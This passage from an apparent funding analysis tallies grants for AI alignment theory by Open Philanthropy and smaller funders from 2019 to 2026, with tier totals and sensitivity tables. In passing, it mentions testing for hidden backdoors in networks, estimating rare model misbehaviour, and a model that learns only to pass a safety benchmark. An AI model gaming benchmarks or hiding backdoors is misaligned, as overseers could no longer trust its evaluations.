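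Both of the Alignment Research Center's grants count as adjacent, as does its 2022 award from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Some coders would classify the first grant as core because most of the center's staff were theorists in March 2022, when it was made, but Open Philanthropy describes it only as general support. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* describes the second the same way.

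The Texas grant is the only one in the core tier. Good Ventures describes it as three years of support for research led by Scott Aaronson "at the intersection of AI safety and computational complexity theory", and Longterm Wiki's *The University of Texas at Austin — Research on AI Safety* (2026) dates it to May 2025. Complexity theory studies how much time, memory or other resources a problem requires. A complexity theorist might ask whether any efficient test could distinguish a network with a hidden backdoor from one without. The answer would be a proof, so the grant is core, although "AI safety" is a wider subject than alignment. Excluding the grant for that reason would leave Open Philanthropy with nothing in the narrow count.

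Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* lists two grants totaling $1,557,000. That is more than the combined $1.22 million Timaeus was due from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list from 2023 to 2025 and Manifund's 2023 regrants.

The philosophy fellowship is adjacent because the same grant, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes*, also paid for a workshop on adversarial robustness and prizes for competitions at a machine learning conference.

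### Grants with little description

Five more grants might have paid for theory, but their descriptions don't show it:

- $885,000 to the University of Texas at Austin for "AI safety research and field-building" led by Christian Tarsney and Brad Knox, listed by Good Ventures
- $342,645 for Lionel Levine's research, in Open Philanthropy's *Cornell University AI Safety Research*
- $153,820 for alignment research by Clark Barrett and Scott Viteri at Stanford, listed by Good Ventures
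- $80,000 for Ben Levinstein's alignment research, in Open Philanthropy's *University of Illinois AI Alignment Research*
- $19,231 for independent technical research, in Open Philanthropy's *Adam Jermyn Independent AI Alignment Research*

They total $1.48 million. The tally excludes them for consistency, since it also excludes the Long-Term Future Fund's grants for "alignment research" with no stated method. The case for including Levine is strongest because the FTX Future Fund described its own grant to him as "alignment theory research".

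Excluding the $1,593,333 that Open Philanthropy lists for Ought in 2020 was a harder decision. Ought studied whether people or AI systems could answer a difficult question by splitting it into easier ones. The idea came partly from conceptual work on alignment, but Ought mostly ran experiments and built tools. Coding this money as theory-led would raise Open Philanthropy's middle count to $15.2 million.

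### The 2025 call for proposals

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), its largest open invitation to alignment researchers, offered about $40 million over five months for technical AI safety research, with typical grants of $50,000 to $5 million. It also shows which kinds of theory the funder wanted, since it listed 21 research areas and marked eight as favourites and three as subject to a high bar.

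Four of the areas were at least partly theoretical:

| Area | Priority |
|---|---|
| Estimating rare misbehaviour from a model's internals | Favourite |
| Theory of inductive biases, or why training favours some solutions over others | Ordinary |
| Conceptual clarity about risks from powerful AI | High bar |
| New approaches to aligning superintelligence | High bar |

The favourite is close to the problem that the Alignment Research Center's heuristic estimators are meant to address. If a model misbehaves on one input in a billion, a tester who tries a million random inputs has about a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing it. Researchers would need to calculate the probability from the model's structure instead.

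The two high-bar areas would suit many agent foundations researchers best, but Open Philanthropy advised applicants considering several areas to avoid those two. It said the list reflected what its evaluators were familiar with and was not an objective ranking of the most important research.

No award in the tally is described as coming from this call, though the Texas grant, made a month after the main deadline, could have come from it. If the 21 areas had received equal shares, the four theoretical ones would have received $7.6 million, enough to put Open Philanthropy ahead in the narrow count. An equal split is unlikely, given the high bar for two of the four, and much of the work on rare misbehaviour would involve experiments. Adding an equal share for the inductive-bias area alone, $1.9 million, would leave the small funders well ahead.

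### Totals by year

Amounts are in millions of dollars. Each column shows one tier, so the middle and broad counts come from adding columns together.

| Year | Small funders: core | Theory-led | Adjacent | Open Philanthropy: core | Theory-led | Adjacent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.65 | 0 |
| 2020 | 0 | 0.88 | 1.07 | 0 | 7.70 | 0 |
| 2021 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 2.17 | 0 | 0 | 11.36 |
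| 2022 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 4.51 | 0 | 0 | 2.64 |
| 2023 | 1.58 | 1.17 | 3.33 | 0 | 0 | 1.43 |
| 2024 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 1.68 | 0.52 | 3.87 | 1.65 | 1.56 | 0 |
| No reliable year | 1.41 | 1.66 | 0.91 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | **6.70** | **5.22** | **16.31** | **1.65** | **11.91** | **15.43** |

The row with no reliable year contains the estimate for uncoded Long-Term Future Fund grants and the allowance for unpublished ones. Some of that money belongs in 2019 and 2020, so the zeros for core theory in those years are too low. The 2024 row includes Manifund's estimate for January to March 2025.

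In 2025, Open Philanthropy and the small funders gave almost the same amount for core theory. Open Philanthropy gave its $1.65 million to one university group, while nearly all of the small funders' $1.68 million went to the six projects that the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported.

### One grant decides the middle count

Without the 2020 grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy's middle total would fall from $13.6 million to $5.9 million, about half the small funders' middle total. Its broad total would fall to $21.3 million, well below the small funders' broad total. Its narrow count would not change.

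Open Philanthropy leads the middle count only if that grant was worth more than $6.06 million. Good Ventures' figure of $6.24 million would give it a lead of less than $0.2 million. The choice between two official databases therefore accounts for most of the gap between Open Philanthropy and the small funders. The small funders' middle total could also plausibly be from $10.3 million to $14.9 million, so the middle count doesn't establish who spent more.

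How MIRI is coded affects the comparison even more than the size of its grant does. The table applies each alternative code to both Open Philanthropy and the small funders, with the small funders' total first. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Coding | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the tally | 6.7 / 1.7 | 11.9 / 13.6 | 28.2 / 29.0 |
| MIRI's 2019 and 2020 grants are core | 7.6 / 12.0 | 11.9 / 13.6 | 28.2 / 29.0 |
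| MIRI's 2019 and 2020 grants are adjacent | 6.7 / 1.7 | 11.0 / 3.2 | 28.2 / 29.0 |
| Alignment Research Center's 2022 grants are core | 8.9 / 3.2 | 14.1 / 15.1 | 28.2 / 29.0 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI is outside the count | 6.7 / 1.7 | 11.9 / 13.6 | 26.2 / 16.5 |
| Vague research grants are core | 7.4 / 3.1 | 12.6 / 15.0 | 28.9 / 30.5 |

The last row adds the five vague grants from Open Philanthropy and the 25 similar ones the Long-Term Future Fund made in 2022 and early 2023.

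MIRI was focused on engineering in 2020, so it is hard to justify treating it as a pure theory institute. Treating it as one would make Open Philanthropy the larger funder of core theory. If the engineering did not depend on theory, the grants should be classified as adjacent, and Open Philanthropy would lose its lead in the middle count.

### Before and after 2022

Open Philanthropy gave most of its money for theory early in the period, and the small funders gave most of theirs later. The split below assigns two-fifths of the small funders' undated money to the years 2019–2021, which roughly fits the Long-Term Future Fund's known payments. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

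| Count | Small funders, 2019–2021 | Open Philanthropy, 2019–2021 | Small funders, 2022–2025 | Open Philanthropy, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 1.6 | 0 | 5.1 | 1.7 |
| Middle | 3.1 | 10.4 | 8.8 | 3.2 |
| Broad | 6.7 | 21.7 | 21.5 | 7.3 |

By the middle count, Open Philanthropy gave more than three times as much as the small funders in the first period, and the small funders gave almost three times as much as Open Philanthropy in the second. This reversal shows who was funding theory at a given time better than the nearly equal seven-year totals do. In 2023, the most recent core or theory-led grant from Open Philanthropy in the tally was the one to MIRI in 2020.

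The reversal is partly due to counting each grant in the period when it was awarded. Open Philanthropy's large grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI covered five years, so if it was spent evenly, about $9.1 million of it paid for work from 2022 onward. Counting that money in the second period would raise Open Philanthropy's broad total for that period to $16.4 million. The small funders' total would still be larger, but by less than a third.

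Counting grants by award date also leaves out some money that MIRI spent during the period. In October 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years and said it aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. About $2.2 million of that would have paid for work after the start of 2019. Counting by award date also includes the whole Texas grant, although most of it was for work after 2025.

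### How many theorists each side supported

The small funders made core grants to at least 27 people or groups, and Open Philanthropy made one. Vanessa Kosoy and CORAL count as one recipient, as do Tamsin Leake and Orthogonal, because each person leads the group. The total excludes anyone the Long-Term Future Fund supported only through uncoded grants.

| Count | Small funders' recipients | Open Philanthropy's recipients |
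|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 27 | 1 |
| Middle | about 50 | 3 |
| Broad | about 70 | 6 |

The number of recipients is a poor guide to how much research the money bought. MIRI is one recipient, but its budget of $7.3 million a year pays for dozens of people. Many of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees were individuals funded for a few months. In the middle count, Open Philanthropy's average recipient got about $4.5 million over the seven years. The small funders' average was about $180,000, excluding the estimated grants.

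The number of recipients shows how many separate ideas a funder was willing to try. A field with three well-funded groups depends on a few research leaders being right, and would lose a lot if one group changed direction, as MIRI did. Funding fifty small recipients spreads that risk, but most of them would struggle to hire anyone or plan beyond the following year.

Open Philanthropy's count could be too low. Since 2023, Open Philanthropy has omitted the recipient's name from most of its pages for grants to individuals, and it has also removed some older names. A small grant to a lone theorist could therefore appear under a title that doesn't identify it as theory.

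### Share of each budget

Open Philanthropy's theory grants were a much smaller part of its AI spending than the small funders' were of theirs.

| Funder and period | Spending used for comparison | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | $29.4M on AI | 5.7% | 7.0% | 20.1% |
| Long-Term Future Fund, coded grants | $11.7M, all causes | 6.1% | 12.9% | 17.0% |
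| Lightspeed Grants, 2023 | $9.6M, all causes | 11.7% | 14.2% | 20.1% |
| Manifund regrants, 2023–2025 | $4.3M, all causes | 1.0% | 9.9% | 11.3% |
| Open Philanthropy, to early 2025 | $450M on AI risk | 0% | 2.6% | 6.1% |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | $324.3M in its main AI fund | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Three of the small funders' rows use spending on all causes, so their shares of AI safety money alone would be higher. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* gives the $450 million as a minimum for more than 310 grants. That total includes grants from before 2019, while the theory grants in that row start in 2019. Leaving out the early years on both sides would change the percentages, but probably not by enough to close the gap.

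These shares are a better measure of a funder's priorities than of how much it supports theory. One per cent of Open Philanthropy's 2025 spending was $3.2 million, more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for core and theory-led work that year. A large funder can therefore spend a small share of its money on theory and still be one of the field's main supporters.

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (22tom, 2024), an earlier attempt to sort Open Philanthropy's grants, also found a drop after 2022. It separated policy from technical grants and grouped the technical ones into clusters, including "Theory". Excluding evaluations and benchmarking, technical grants fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023, with a projected $10.8 million for 2024. The broad theory grants in the tally would be 4.3 per cent of the 2022 figure and 3.3 per cent of the 2023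 figure.

That analysis can't confirm the theory total, because 22tom usually classified grants by title alone and warned of errors. But the overall decline suggests that Open Philanthropy was cutting back on many kinds of technical research in 2024, so the year with no theory grants doesn't necessarily mean it disliked theory in particular.

### What the database leaves out

Open Philanthropy publishes almost all of its grants. *Our process for publishing grant pages* says the organization withholds some because publicity could endanger the grantee, help the grantee's political opponents or invade somebody's privacy. Mathematical research seems less likely than advocacy to raise the first two concerns, though a theorist might well want privacy.

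Publication delays probably matter more. Open Philanthropy sometimes delays publishing a grant's page at the grantee's request or because of a backlog, and it sometimes puts several related grants on one page. A copy of the database made soon after the 2025 call could therefore miss many of the call's awards.

Amounts also change after publication. Open Philanthropy updated the 2019 MIRI figure nine months after the award. The amount in Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, which covers an experimental programme from 2022, was updated after about three years. A 2025 copy of Open Philanthropy's list shows no amount for the Texas grant, so a program adding up that column would calculate the funder's core theory spending as zero.

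The amount of missing money is large in absolute terms. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and field-building. By October 2024, 22tom had found $28 million of technical grants in that year's database. Grants made later in the year and the wider categories explain some of the $140 million difference for 2024, but it is too large to attribute entirely to them with any confidence.

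For 2025, the $351 million is at least $27 million more than the public total for the main AI fund, which also covers policy. Small funders lead by about $5 million in the narrow count. If the gap were exactly $27 million, core theory would have to make up 19 per cent of it to erase that lead, compared with 0.5 per cent of the published money. A share that high seems unlikely, but the gap could be much larger than $27 million. In the middle and broad counts, the totals are close enough that a few missing grants could change which side is ahead.

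### Resolution and the 2026 round

Two developments in 2026 changed the comparison. Neither is in the totals above.

The first is the $160 million that Coefficient Giving approved for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient Giving says this is its largest AI safety grant. The base is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. By the broad count, the base alone is almost twice what both sides together gave over the previous seven years.

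Resolution plans to do "semiautomated alignment theory", in which AI systems do part of the theoretical work, and to run experiments on small and medium-sized models. Its founders argue that AI systems are now good enough to make real progress on theory, and that theory offers better ways to check whether an answer is right. For example, a proof checker can reject a flawed proof, but a model that scores well on a safety benchmark may only have learned to pass the benchmark.

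Resolution describes a portfolio of interacting research areas, so the grant could be either theory-led or adjacent. The convention for close cases puts it in the adjacent tier. The narrow and middle counts would then not change, even though this may be the largest sum anyone has committed to a group doing alignment theory. If 6.2 per cent of the base paid for core theory, that amount would equal everything the small funders gave for core theory from 2019 to 2025.

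However, Resolution's budget will pay for fewer theorists per dollar than earlier funding did. The budget includes computing for AI systems as well as experiments, and the organisation pays well above the usual salaries at non-profits and universities. It also has a small budget for grants, so some of this money may eventually reach theorists elsewhere.

Coefficient Giving also approved an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman establish an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It made the decision 12 days after the first conversation. The institute could produce much theory, but its stated purpose is closer to field-building. Manifund notes that neither this grant nor Resolution's appears in the public database, so a 2026 total based on that database would omit $170 million.

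The second development was Dustin Moskovitz's arrival as a funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists each donor's share of an award separately:

| Recipient | Jaan Tallinn | Dustin Moskovitz |
|---|---|---|
| Dovetail | $19,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Eisenstat Research Program | $65,000 | $435,000 |
| AFFINE, technical research | $37,000 | $166,000 |
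| James Payor | $9,000 | $198,000 |
| Total | $130,000 | $1,799,000 |

Moskovitz supplied 93 per cent of the $1.93 million for these four core projects, compared with 46 per cent of the whole round. The largest award went to Dovetail, Alex Altair's agent foundations group, but Moskovitz's share would still be 88 per cent without it. He supplied only 37 per cent of the funding for the theory-led groups Timaeus and Simplex.

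Tallinn's recommended funding for core theory fell from $1.67 million in 2025 to $130,000 for these four projects, although his total for the main round hardly changed. He might have paid for more of this work if Moskovitz had not joined, because money from one donor can replace money from another when both use the same process. The drop therefore doesn't show that Tallinn lost interest in theory, and Moskovitz's $1.8 million may have increased the theorists' total funding by less than that amount.

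The awards in this round could also be counted on either side of the comparison. They count as small-funder grants in the totals because the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators recommended them. If grants were sorted by original donor, nearly all of the money would move to Open Philanthropy's side. Projects that depended on Tallinn in 2025 now depend mostly on the fortune behind the field's largest funder, although different people choose the grants.

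Lightcone Commons will make this separation even harder. According to Manifund, Tallinn tentatively offered $10 million for its first round if others matched it, and Moskovitz about $5 million. The organisers expected to grant about $45 million in total but had not published a list of recipients by 1 November 2026. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which is moving onto the platform, already funds work on a theoretical problem, how to build AI systems that accept correction and shutdown. In its first round, it gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants.
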